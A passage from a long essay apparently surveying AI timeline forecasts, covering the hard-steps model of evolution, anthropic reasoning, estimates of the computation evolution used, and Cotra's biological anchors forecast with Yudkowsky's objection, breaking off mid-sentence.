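Kurzweil's first reason was that software does improve. In 1985, he said, a $5,000 speech recognition program recognised 1,000 words and required the speaker to pause between them. By the time of his reply, a $50 program recognised 100,000 words and could follow continuous speech. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled every six years. His second reason was that engineers can copy the brain. Lloyd Watts had modelled more than a dozen of the regions that process sound, and his software could pick out one speaker from background noise. Kurzweil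 expected detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years. Finally, he argued that programs that organise themselves by learning from data can be complex without being brittle.

The last of these has turned out to be the best. Chatbots answer questions in ordinary English without rules written by hand, and a misspelled word rarely makes them fail outright. But engineers found the methods behind them without a map of the brain's regions, so mapping those regions, which Kurzweil thought gave a specific route to human-level intelligence, has contributed much less. Lanier can also fairly say that people had to invent the new methods, and that no hardware trend predicted when they would.

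Kurzweil's estimate that programmers' productivity doubles every six years doesn't tell us when the software will be ready either. It implies that they would be about 32 times as productive after thirty years, but nobody knows whether the job needs a factor of 32 or 32 million. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of his 2005 book, similarly criticizes him for arguing that knowledge of the brain is growing exponentially without measuring that growth in years or comparing it with hardware, which leaves it unclear whether the software would be ready in time.

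Gerald Loeb, a biomedical engineer, thinks that learning more about the brain may push back the date when hardware matches it. *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"* (Loeb, 2015) compares AI with space travel. Rockets improved enormously, but astronomers were meanwhile discovering that the universe was far bigger than anyone had thought, so the destination receded faster than the rockets advanced. Similarly, he says, engineers are close to putting as many transistors on a chip as the brain has neurons, but neuroscientists have now learned that a neuron is vastly more complicated than a transistor.

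This is a good objection to promising a brain emulation by a given year. It is a weaker objection to forecasting when computers will match human ability, because finding another mechanism inside neurons doesn't make any human task harder. Estimates of the brain's computing power have gone down as well as up, as Kurzweil's did.

Moravec defended hardware forecasts against critics who said in the 1990s that AI had got nowhere despite decades of exponential growth in computing. He answered that AI researchers had not benefited from that growth. As funding fell, they moved from machines costing millions of dollars to ones costing $10,000, and from 1960 to 1990 the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS, which he compares to an insect's. Once that power began doubling every year, programs that read print, recognised speech and steered cars soon followed. Text-reading programs,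 for example, used hand-written descriptions of letter shapes at 10 MIPS and could learn unusual typefaces at 100 MIPS.

However, he also predicted in Scientific American that perhaps by 2010 there would be robots as big as people, with lizard-like minds running at 20,000 MIPS, that could dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. The processing power was available early, since by his account a few high-end desktop computers had already reached 50,000 MIPS in 2008. But the robots did not appear in 2010, and they are still not common.

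Moravec said it would count against his view if computers became powerful enough to match the whole brain but still lacked some human or animal skill. Brains would then, he argued, have some ability that computers lack. That conclusion seems too strong, because programmers may not have found the right program yet. Grace concluded more cautiously that if the world passes human-level hardware and nothing much happens, then hardware was not overwhelmingly important, and the remaining difficulty is finding the program. In a 2020 forecast for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra tried to quantify the difficulty of that search by estimating the computation needed to train such a program as well as to run it.

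## What evolution's long search says about the difficulty

Natural selection is the only process known to have produced a human mind, and it took about four billion years. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) collects dates for the main stages and estimates that the brightening Sun will make Earth unfit for complex life in another 0.8 to 1.3 billion years.

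| Event | Years ago |
|---|---|
| Earth forms | 4.54 billion |
| Oceans form | 4.4 to 4.2 billion |
| Earliest evidence of life | 4.1 to 3.5 billion |
| Earliest evidence of eukaryotes, complex cells with a nucleus | 1.9 to 1.6 billion |
| First nervous systems | Less than 1 billion, but at least 560 million |
| The human and chimpanzee lines separate | 6 million |
| Brains in the human line roughly triple in size | Mostly the last 3 million |
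| *Homo sapiens* appears | 200,000 |
| Earliest known art | 80,000 |

Earth is not a fair sample of what evolution does, because we could only have found ourselves on a planet where evolution produced intelligence. Both optimists and pessimists treat it as one. Optimists such as Moravec and Chalmers say that if a blind process produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to as well. Pessimists say that if evolution needed a whole planet and billions of years, the problem must be extremely hard.

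### Why a long wait says little about difficulty

The physicist Brandon Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, worked out what this does to the dates. Suppose that intelligence requires one unlikely step, which has the same small chance of happening in any million years. Left alone forever, a planet would wait τ years for it on average. But the planet is only habitable for T years, and if the step doesn't happen by then, nobody is around to ask about it. On the planets where it does happen in time, the average wait is

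τ − T / (e^(T/τ) − 1).

If the window is 5 billion years and τ is 10 billion years, the step happens in time on 39% of planets, and on those planets it takes 2.3 billion years on average. If τ is 1,000 billion years, the step happens in time on only 0.5% of planets, where it takes 2.5 billion years on average. The step is a hundred times harder in the second case, yet observers would see almost the same date. When τ is much longer than the window, a successful step is about equally likely to happen at any time in the window, so its average date is near the middle.

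Carter's model allows for several such "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than the window. The chance of completing n of them by time t grows as tⁿ. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) uses the same model and compares the steps to the six or seven hard mutations that human cancer typically requires. On the lucky planets, the steps fall like n random points scattered over the window and then sorted, so the expected date of step k is

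kT / (n + 1),

however much the steps differ in difficulty. The time left over after the last one is T/(n + 1) on average.

Shulman and Bostrom quote an example from the economist Robin Hanson. Someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. We hear only about the successful attempts. In one of these, the sorted times might be 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. We could guess which times belong to the two easiest locks, but the other three times are too similar to tell apart. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would take about 0.2 or 0.3 hours in a successful attempt.

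Earth's history fits this pattern fairly well. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider four steps (life, eukaryotes, sexual reproduction and intelligence) in a 5.2-billion-year window that opened 4.2 billion years ago. The formula gives average dates of about 3.2, 2.1, 1.1 and 0.04 billion years ago for these steps, and the dates they use are 3.8, 1.8, 1.2 and roughly now. The match is weak evidence because, under the model, the dates on any one planet would typically miss these averages by close to a billion years, so many other histories would have fitted as well.

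The pessimists' inference therefore fails in its simple form, since observers would expect to see a wait of about four billion years whether the steps were hard or extremely hard. But the dates limit how *many* hard steps there were. Carter first thought that Earth was only about halfway through its habitable life, which suggested one or two. He later raised the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), because Earth seemed to have only about a billion habitable years left. If 80% of the window has passed, the chance that n hard steps finish this early, given that they finish at all, is 0.8ⁿ. That is 21% for seven steps but about one in five billion for a hundred. Evolution can't have required a long series of hard steps, unless Earth would have become uninhabitable much sooner than climate models predict.

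### From late arrival to rare intelligence

Carter himself argued less directly from the dates that intelligence is very unlikely to evolve. If it usually evolved quickly, we should have found ourselves on a much younger planet. If it usually took about as long as the Sun lasts, that would be a strange coincidence, because a star's lifetime and the pace of evolution depend on unrelated processes. The remaining possibility is that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than the Sun lasts, and we are one of the exceptions.

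Snyder-Beattie and colleagues turned this into a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a range of possibilities and updates it on the evidence. They assumed that each step's expected time was equally likely to fall in any tenfold range between 10⁻¹⁴ billion years, about as fast as bacteria divide, and 10¹⁰ billion years. They then scored each combination of expected times by

(probability of the observed dates) / (probability that all n steps finish within T).

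The division corrects for the fact that nobody observes a failure. As the expected times grow, the numerator and denominator shrink together, and the score levels off at n!/Tⁿ instead of falling to zero. The data can therefore rule out steps that are very fast but not steps that are very slow.

With three steps (life, eukaryotes and intelligence), the starting assumptions gave a 27% probability that an Earth-like planet has more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence. After the update, that probability fell to 0.2%. The probability that the chance is better than one in 10¹² fell from 51% to 6%.

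The drop comes from the dates, but the extreme rarity comes mostly from the starting assumptions. The dates fit a step that takes 100 billion years about as well as one that takes a billion times longer, so the answer depends on the longest duration the assumptions allow. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues admit that their upper limit is arbitrary. They calculated that it would have to be as low as about 40 billion years per step for there to be a 10% probability that intelligence has a better than one-in-ten chance of evolving on a planet like Earth. They consider such a limit unreasonably low, because a step might require a rare combination of changes that are useless individually. Human language might be an example, although some researchers think it evolved gradually under selection, as the eye did.

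Even if civilizations are rare, that matters less for engineers than it seems to. The calculation treats all the steps alike, so it can't show which one was hard. If the unlikely step was the origin of life, civilizations could be extremely rare even though brains evolve fairly easily wherever there are animals. Engineers don't have to repeat that step, because building a computer doesn't require reinventing the living cell.

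### Was the delay just geology?

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, think there may have been no hard steps. They took the five steps proposed most often in earlier work (life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, eukaryotes, animals and humans) and asked, without doing new statistics, whether geology and biology could explain why each seems to have happened only once, and why so late.

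An evolutionary step that seems to have happened only once wasn't necessarily unlikely. Other lineages may have taken it and died out without leaving recognisable fossils. Plants and algae, for example, got their photosynthetic machinery when an ancestor absorbed a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long believed this had happened only once, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing around 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species are known, and if they had died out a billion years ago, we wouldn't know they had existed. The first lineage to take a step may also occupy the available niche and keep later ones out, or change the planet so that the step can't happen again, just as life could hardly start afresh in today's oxygen-rich atmosphere.

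Oxygen is also their main explanation for the delay. People can't live permanently with less than about 53 to 59% of the present oxygen level, and the atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago. Humans were impossible for the first 91% of Earth's history. Eukaryotes and animals need less oxygen, but they probably couldn't have appeared in the first half of that history. On this view, we arrived late because the planet took a long time to become suitable for us, and Carter was wrong to think a delay was hard to explain.

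This is a good objection to arguing from lateness alone. But Mills and colleagues don't claim to have falsified the hard-steps model, and their alternative has gaps. It requires both oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the later rise in oxygen to be fairly likely, and they acknowledge that an unlikely geological transition would bring back a hard step of another kind. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had also tried a version in which intelligence could evolve only after there were vertebrates on land, which required enough oxygen. This made fast steps more plausible, but over 60% of the probability still went to a chance of intelligence below one in 10¹². That result depends on the same wide range of starting assumptions, so it doesn't settle much either.

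Andrew Watson, who has worked on the hard steps model for years, still finds it attractive. In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (2025), he notes that it gives the simplest explanation of why we see no sign of intelligent life elsewhere. Mills and colleagues expect telescopes to help settle the question. If their view is right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough.

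### What our own existence shows

The optimists' argument depends on a premise they often leave out, that if evolution produced human intelligence, it wasn't very hard for evolution to do so. Shulman and Bostrom test this premise by comparing two possibilities. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from simple nervous systems to human minds, and evolution completes it on most planets with life. In the other, evolution produces such minds on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. In both cases, every civilization will look back and find that evolution produced its ancestors.

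Carter compares this kind of evidence to catching a mouse in a mousetrap. Suppose you want to know whether mice or rats are eating the wheat in a barn, and the first animal you catch is a mouse. That is evidence that mice are to blame if the trap could hold either animal. But if the trap is too small for a rat, you would have caught a mouse even if rats were doing nearly all the damage, as long as there were a few mice about.

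Whether our existence is as uninformative as the mouse depends on a dispute about how to reason from the fact that you exist. Shulman and Bostrom explain it with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms, knowing all this, and have to judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

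Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as though you were picked at random from the people who actually exist. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If you then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone would be in those rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people would be if it landed tails.

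Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence for possibilities with more people in them. Before you see your room number, tails is therefore 100 times as likely as heads. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms makes the two equally likely.

If you apply SSA to evolved intelligent beings, we can't infer anything from our existence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, since all such beings come from planets where it did. If you apply SIA, the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily gets an advantage because it implies many more observers. In the example with 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets, the advantage is a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, so other evidence could favour hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one and hardly make a difference.

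SIA favours the view that intelligence takes a few billion years to evolve and often succeeds, because if it always appeared quickly, few observers would find themselves on a planet as old as ours. This still gives the optimists their missing premise almost regardless of the biology, which is a good reason to be suspicious of SIA. By the same reasoning, anyone who gives any chance at all to an infinite universe full of observers like us has to become certain of it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out similar consequences and accept that SIA would undermine their result, but they leave open whether the assumption is right.

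Philosophers haven't settled the matter, so it seems unwise to rest an engineering forecast on SIA. The better test of the optimists' argument is whether it survives under SSA, with evidence from biology.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The selection effect guarantees that we will find every step our own ancestors needed, but not that we will find the same ability in other branches of life. Suppose you think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% of planets like ours or on all of them. People don't need bats to exist, so finding echolocation here makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar abilities, can therefore show that an ability is easy to evolve.

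Several kinds of intelligence pass this test. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless have large nervous systems, remember what they learn and use tools. The line that led to crows split from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools and seem comparable to great apes in several tests.

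This makes it unlikely that evolving from the first nervous systems to the abilities of a crow required an enormous fluke. But Shulman's slides on the subject list three possibilities that the evidence leaves open. Human intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve all the way from the worm. It may require a hard step beyond crows and chimpanzees. Or the worm may, by luck, have had an unusually good kind of nervous system that benefited all its descendants.

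The last possibility is hard to exclude because all these animals inherited neurons from the same source. Eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but they all rely on light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. Timing can't exclude it either. Nervous systems might appear quickly on most planets but usually be of a kind that can't develop much further. If the first kind to appear also prevents others from becoming established, each planet gets only one chance, and the history of a planet where it succeeds will look ordinary.

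Engineers have more reason to worry that evolution faced a hard step after reaching the intelligence of crows and chimpanzees, because no other living species has human-level abilities. But this is weaker evidence of a hard step than it seems, since humans spread across the world and may have driven their closest rivals, such as the Neanderthals, to extinction. A second intelligent species might therefore seldom get the chance to evolve beside the first. Mills and colleagues add that tool use, problem solving and most other parts of human intelligence have precursors in other animals.

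Shulman and Bostrom infer from the hard-steps model that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our line separated from the chimpanzees'. If there were five hard steps, the chance that the last two fell so close together is about 0.5%. One could still have occurred in that time, and Carter suggested "the final breakthrough in cerebral development" as one of his hard steps. Even if only one idea is missing, it could hold up engineers for a long time.

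Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA strongly supports the optimists' premise, while SSA gives it mixed and perhaps moderate support. That seems right. The biological evidence counts against many specific reasons why intelligence might be hard to evolve, especially after the first nervous systems appeared, but it doesn't show that the whole path was easy.

### Evolution's time and an engineer's time

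Even if intelligence was easy for evolution to produce, it doesn't follow that people will find it easy. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the optimists also need evidence that engineers are good at this kind of problem, evidence that can't come from evolution. Four billion years is also a poor estimate of the work involved, since there are reasons to think it is too high and others to think it is too low.

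Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, whether or not it increases intelligence, and a bigger brain uses more energy and delays adulthood. Where animals tend to die young, they have little time to benefit from learning. Much of the selection on any species acts on other traits, such as immune defences against parasites that keep evolving. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can get stuck on a design that is better than any similar design but worse than a very different one. An engineer can select directly for reasoning, set progressively harder tests and discard a whole approach that isn't working.

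Carter tried to estimate how much this lack of direction slowed evolution. A mutation with a selective advantage s spreads through a large population in roughly (ln I)/s generations, where I is the amount of information in the genome. The logarithm is at most about 20, so a mutation with a 1% advantage takes some 2,000 generations to spread. Sexual reproduction lets many mutations spread at once. He concluded that evolution took tens of thousands of times longer than it would have under strong selection aimed steadily at the present result. That assumes selection could have favored every change along the way, which nobody has shown.

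Generations are also long. At 25 years each, only about 240,000 separate us from our common ancestor with chimpanzees. A computer that could test one generation of designs per hour would get through that many in about 27 years. Engineers can also test designs that couldn't survive in nature, whereas every intermediate animal had to grow from a single cell, feed itself and survive with the brain it had.

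But evolution ran an enormous number of trials at once. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive today. Before farming, there were probably fewer than ten million people at any time, but each of them tested a brain for a lifetime. Counting only the years leaves out these parallel trials, and a laboratory that copied the method would have to run them too.

Evolution also had a ready-made test environment in the real world, where weather, predators, food and other minds did not have to be simulated. Simulating such a world in full detail would take an impractical amount of computation, and using robots in the real one would be very slow because their trials would run in real time. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that so much realism is necessary. They think a simpler environment designed to reward abstract reasoning could work better than a copy of nature, but they don't demonstrate this.

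If intelligence depended on extraordinary luck, Earth's history leaves out most of the trials, because the planets where evolution failed to produce it also count. In that case, an engineer who reran Earth's evolution once, with the same populations and the same four billion years, would almost certainly get no intelligence.

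## How much computation it would take to repeat the search

A single rerun of evolution might well fail, but it is still possible to estimate what one would cost. The basic sum is

total FLOP = nervous systems alive at once × FLOP/s in each × seconds elapsed.

### Counting evolution's operations

Shulman and Bostrom assume that each of the 10¹⁹ insects alive today has 10⁵ neurons, as a fruit fly does, and multiply the total by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons. The computation needed to simulate them depends on how detailed each model neuron is. A very simple one takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, and one that uses the Hodgkin–Huxley equations takes 1.2 million. Finer models might take 10,000 times more than Hodgkin–Huxley, and models that lump neurons together might take 1,000 times less than the simple one. They estimate that a computer would need between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s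 to simulate a billion years of this neural activity in one year.

A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the total would be between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. The lower figure looks like a slip, though. At one FLOP/s per neuron, their cheapest case, the speed comes to

10²⁵ × 1 × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ FLOP/s,

which is 1,000 times what they give, so their total should start at about 3 × 10⁴¹.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, counts worms instead. About 10²¹ nematodes, or roundworms, are alive at any time. The best-studied species has around 7,500 synapses, so she allows each worm 10,000 FLOP/s. The first animals with neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. The total is

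10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

If each human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, all the human brains alive today together perform nearly as many as the worms do. But humans didn't exist for most of the period, and Cotra reasons that our average ancestor was tiny. Her total is lower than most of Shulman and Bostrom's range mainly because she assumes about 30 FLOP/s per neuron, far less than even their simple model does.

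Nematodes are only a stand-in for our ancestors, and no single ancestral species can have had close to 10²¹ members. Counting that many animals makes sense only if the evolution of all the other species, as predators, prey and competitors, was part of the search too. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) started from energy instead of a count of animals and arrived at upper limits of 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure. The project was part-time and lasted only two months, but the agreement suggests that her figure isn't wildly wrong as an estimate of the computation nervous systems did.

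### The cost of a world to evolve in

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, objects that a rerun of evolution would have to simulate the environment, which evolution already had, as well as the nervous systems. The environment could easily take most of the computation. If simulating each worm's surroundings took a billion FLOP/s, a hundred-thousandth of what one consumer graphics card can do, the total would rise from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁶ FLOP. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* also argues that Cotra's figure may vastly understate the upper limit.

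The search could also take far less computation. Shulman and Bostrom think testing an animal's competence could take far fewer operations than simulating its brain for a whole lifetime, and an engineer could avoid much of natural selection's waste. They say the reduction could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude for all anyone knows. Reducing 10⁴¹ FLOP by 25 orders of magnitude leaves 10¹⁶ FLOP, which an H100 could do in about ten seconds. The estimate is too uncertain to establish whether artificial evolution is practical.

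In *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, the roboticist Alan Winfield first estimates how much energy natural evolution used. Adding up the food energy of seven ancestral populations, from single-celled organisms to early humans, gives 8,000 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules). Counting all the sunlight available to living things instead gives 5.7 × 10¹² exajoules, about 700 million times as much.

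For artificial evolution he uses the formula

E = g × p × e,

where g is the number of generations, p is the population and e is the energy needed to simulate and test one individual. A simulated robot with a worm-sized network of about 300 neurons used 9 joules an hour, some 2,000 times what a tiny real organism uses. A network as complex as a human brain would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹² times as much, and more for longer tests, so he puts e at 0.1 exajoules. He then multiplies by a million to cover generations, populations, competing species and failed runs. The result is 100,000 exajoules, or nearly 200 years of all human energy use at the 2010 level.

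Winfield's figure for the energy per individual is much too high for current chips, and his million trials are far too few. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a human-sized network on Nvidia's Rubin chips would draw 500 watts. Over a lifetime of 10⁹ seconds it would use 5 × 10¹¹ joules, which is 200,000 times less than Winfield allows. A million such lifetimes would use as much energy as humanity used in eight hours of 2010. But about 240,000 generations separate us from our common ancestor with chimpanzees. With a breeding population of 10,000, that makes 2.4 billion lifetimes, which would take around 2 × 10³³ FLOP and roughly two years of human energy use. This rerun would cover only the last six million years and would have to start from a program as capable as that ancestor. It would also need an environment, which these figures don't include.

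Rerunning the search from the first neurons looks impossible on ordinary hardware. At Rubin's efficiency, 10⁴¹ FLOP would take 5 × 10²⁸ joules, the energy of all the sunlight that reaches Earth in 9,000 years. Even at the best efficiency Ho and colleagues expect from current technology, it would take about 60 years of that sunlight.

### One lifetime, and the largest training runs

A child doesn't repeat evolution. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a person takes about 32 years to become fully productive, growing up takes

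10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is 17 orders of magnitude less than Cotra's figure for evolution, and AI companies have already trained models with more computation than this. Google trained its language model PaLM with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is the largest widely cited estimate for a single model, though companies rarely publish such figures and some have probably used more since.

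Grok 4's training therefore took as much computation as 500 human lifetimes, or 50 seconds of evolution. The number of lifetimes depends on the estimate of the brain's speed. It falls to five at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, and to 1/2,000 of a lifetime at Dettmers's 10²¹.

PaLM didn't match an educated adult, so on the central estimate, a lifetime's computation was not enough with the methods of 2022. Part of the reason is that babies don't start from nothing. Cotra suggests that they may be born with expectations about faces, objects and the structure of language. If so, some of a child's learning happened during evolution, and the lifetime figure doesn't include the computation it took.

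Artificial networks have also needed far more experience than people do. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a 2020 language model, on 300 billion tokens. Cotra calculates that reading this much at a human pace would take about 100 lifetimes. AlphaStar, a program from Google's DeepMind that plays the strategy game StarCraft, practised for 10,000 lifetimes.

How soon anyone could go from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to 10⁴¹ depends heavily on whether growth continues. The factor is 2 × 10¹⁴, and the largest training runs have recently grown about fivefold a year. At that rate the wait is

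log(2 × 10¹⁴) / log 5 ≈ 20 years.

If spending and power supplies stopped growing and only chip efficiency improved, the rate would be closer to 1.4-fold a year and the wait would be 98 years. Ordinary chips couldn't sustain either rate for long enough, because they would reach their efficiency limit well before the wait was over. At 1.4-fold a year, the 207-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues think remained for the H100 would run out in 16 years.

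### Why some searches cost so much less

Nearly all modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which gets much more information out of each trial than mutation and selection do. Suppose a network has N weights and its trainers want to reduce its errors. Gradient descent works like this:

1. Run the network on some examples and measure the error.
2. Work backwards through the network to calculate how the error would change if each weight moved slightly. This takes only about twice as much computation as running the network forwards.
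3. Move every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat.

Suppose you can only train a network by changing its weights at random, running it again and keeping the change if the error falls. With N weights, a random change points nearly at right angles to the best direction, and the overlap between the two is typically around 1/√N. If the error has a simple bowl shape, the improvement is proportional to the square of the overlap, so it takes roughly N random trials to make as much progress as one gradient step. A network with 100 billion weights would need roughly 100 billion trials.

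This doesn't mean that evolution was 100 billion times less efficient than training a network, because evolution changed a genome of 750 megabytes, not individual synapses, and left most of the detailed adjustment to learning. It also tested many mutations in parallel, and sex combined the useful ones. Gradient descent needs an error that changes smoothly as the weights change, while mutation and selection can work with anything that affects survival, including changes to the basic plan of the brain.

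AlphaStar is better evidence that the gap is large. Its training took about 10²³ FLOP, a hundredth of a second of evolution by Cotra's figures. If the two searches were equally efficient, she points out, it should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably like tiny jellyfish. It played StarCraft better than nearly all human players. (It could do nothing else, of course, and a jellyfish has to stay alive.)

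Language models have another advantage, because they learn from trillions of words written by people. Evolution had to produce minds capable of arithmetic and argument without any examples to copy. A model trained on what those minds wrote doesn't have to repeat the search that produced them.

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin, in *Proving Darwin* (2012), offers a toy model in which you can compare different kinds of search exactly. An organism is a computer program that prints a whole number and stops, and its fitness is the size of that number. The target is BB(N), the largest number that any program of up to N bits can print. A mutation is itself a short program that turns the current organism into a new one, and the new one replaces the old if it is fitter. Three methods of reaching the target take very different numbers of trials:

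| Method | Trials needed | For N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Blind search, which writes a whole new program at random each time | About 2ᴺ | 10³⁰ |
| Cumulative evolution, which keeps each improvement | Between N² and N³ | 10⁴ to 10⁶ |
| Informed design, which chooses the best mutation at each step | About N | 100 |

The middle result comes from a particular series of mutations. The first N bits of Ω, the probability that a random program eventually stops, are enough to calculate BB(N). Chaitin's organism holds an estimate of Ω that is too low, and mutation k adds 2⁻ᵏ to it. If that takes the estimate above Ω, the new organism never stops running and the mutation fails. Trying mutations 1 to N in order gives the first N bits, so a designer who knows this needs N steps. In evolution, each mutation has to turn up by chance. Mutation k takes a little over log₂ k bits to write down, so it turns up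 about once every k(log₂ k)² trials, and the waits add up to a little more than N² trials.

Chaitin's model explains why evolution could succeed where random guessing, which discards everything it finds, is hopeless. It is less useful for estimating how much computation engineers would need. To reject mutations that would run forever, Chaitin has to assume an oracle that solves the halting problem, which no program can do. He also counts trials without counting the work in each one, and he gives evolution a single organism instead of a population. His designer knows the best next step in advance, which AI researchers don't. The square root of 10⁴¹ is therefore not a sound estimate of the computation needed to design a mind.

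### Cotra's forecast

Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used both biological totals in a forecast of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked when somebody would be able to afford the computation to train such a model. Nobody knew how much computation that would take, so she made six guesses, her "biological anchors", and gave each a weight.

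Three of them assume a large neural network that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s when it thinks at human speed, ten times her estimate for the brain, because she expects engineers to do somewhat worse than nature. The training cost is

(10¹⁶ FLOP per second of experience) × (seconds per example) × (number of examples).

The number of examples grows with the size of the network. The length of each example, which she calls the effective horizon, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network helped. It takes about a second to find out whether a guess at the next word was right, but it might take a year to find out whether a business plan was good. With 10¹⁴ examples, horizons of 32 seconds, nine hours and one year require roughly 3 × 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 3 × 10³⁷ FLOP. These figures are close to the medians of her full calculation.

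The genome anchor assumes long horizons but only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes. For the lifetime anchor, she multiplies 10²⁴ by about 1,000, partly because artificial networks need so much data. She then gives less weight to totals that companies could already afford, because somebody would probably have built such a model by now.

The table gives her medians and weights, and how long it would take to reach each median from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP if methods didn't improve.

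| Anchor | Median FLOP | Weight | Years at fivefold growth | Years at 1.4-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2 | 9 |
| Network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 6 | 29 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 10 | 46 |
| Network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 11 | 53 |
| Network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 16 | 77 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 20 | 98 |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that even evolution's total is too low, in which case she assumes no transformative AI this century.

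She then estimated when each amount would become affordable. According to Epoch AI's 2022 summary, she expected better methods to halve the computation needed every two to three years. She expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years and level off after falling by a factor of a million. Spending on a single training run would rise to at most 1% of the GDP of the richest country. From these assumptions, she estimated an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052.

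### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in 2021 with an essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that evolution, a growing brain and a future AI project use computation in completely different ways, so the amount one used is almost no guide to how much another needs. He also expected researchers to find new methods that no efficiency trend would capture.

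*Biological Anchors* (2022), Scott Alexander's review of the dispute on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes one of Yudkowsky's examples. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a top professional Go player in 2016. If methods had only been doubling in efficiency every two to three years, someone using 2006 methods should have needed just 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power to play as well. Yudkowsky thought this absurd. In 2006 researchers had barely begun to work out how to train networks with many layers, and 16 times as much hardware would not have solved that problem.

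Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had already defended a more limited use of the anchors on his blog, Cold Takes. He accepted that transformative AI almost certainly won't arrive through brute-force trial and error, as Cotra's model assumes. But he used the anchors to set a latest likely date rather than to predict the date itself, because by the time there is enough computation for the crude method to work, people will probably have found a better one.

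Yudkowsky seems right that these totals can't be used to predict a date. Karnofsky's argument works only if the crude method would succeed with that much computation, which is hardest to believe for the evolution anchor. That anchor leaves out the environment and assumes that one successful planet is typical, which is unsafe because of the observation selection effect. Cotra thinks 10⁴¹ FLOP or less would probably be enough, mostly because trained networks had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with far less computation than evolution used. That is a good reason, but it comes from experience with machines and doesn't depend on the worm count.

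### How the forecast has done

In February 2026, Alexander concluded in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the forecast's date was about 20 years too late. He relied on John Crox's 2025 assessment of the researcher Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model. Crox compared both models' assumptions with Epoch AI's data. Alexander gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, but Cotra's figure is 10⁴¹.

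Cotra had done well on spending and on the price of computation. Her large error was about methods. She had assumed that they would become about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI estimated that they had become three times as efficient. Multiplying computation by efficiency gives what forecasters call effective compute. The models expected this to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Going from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to 10³⁵, near the middle of Cotra's anchors, takes

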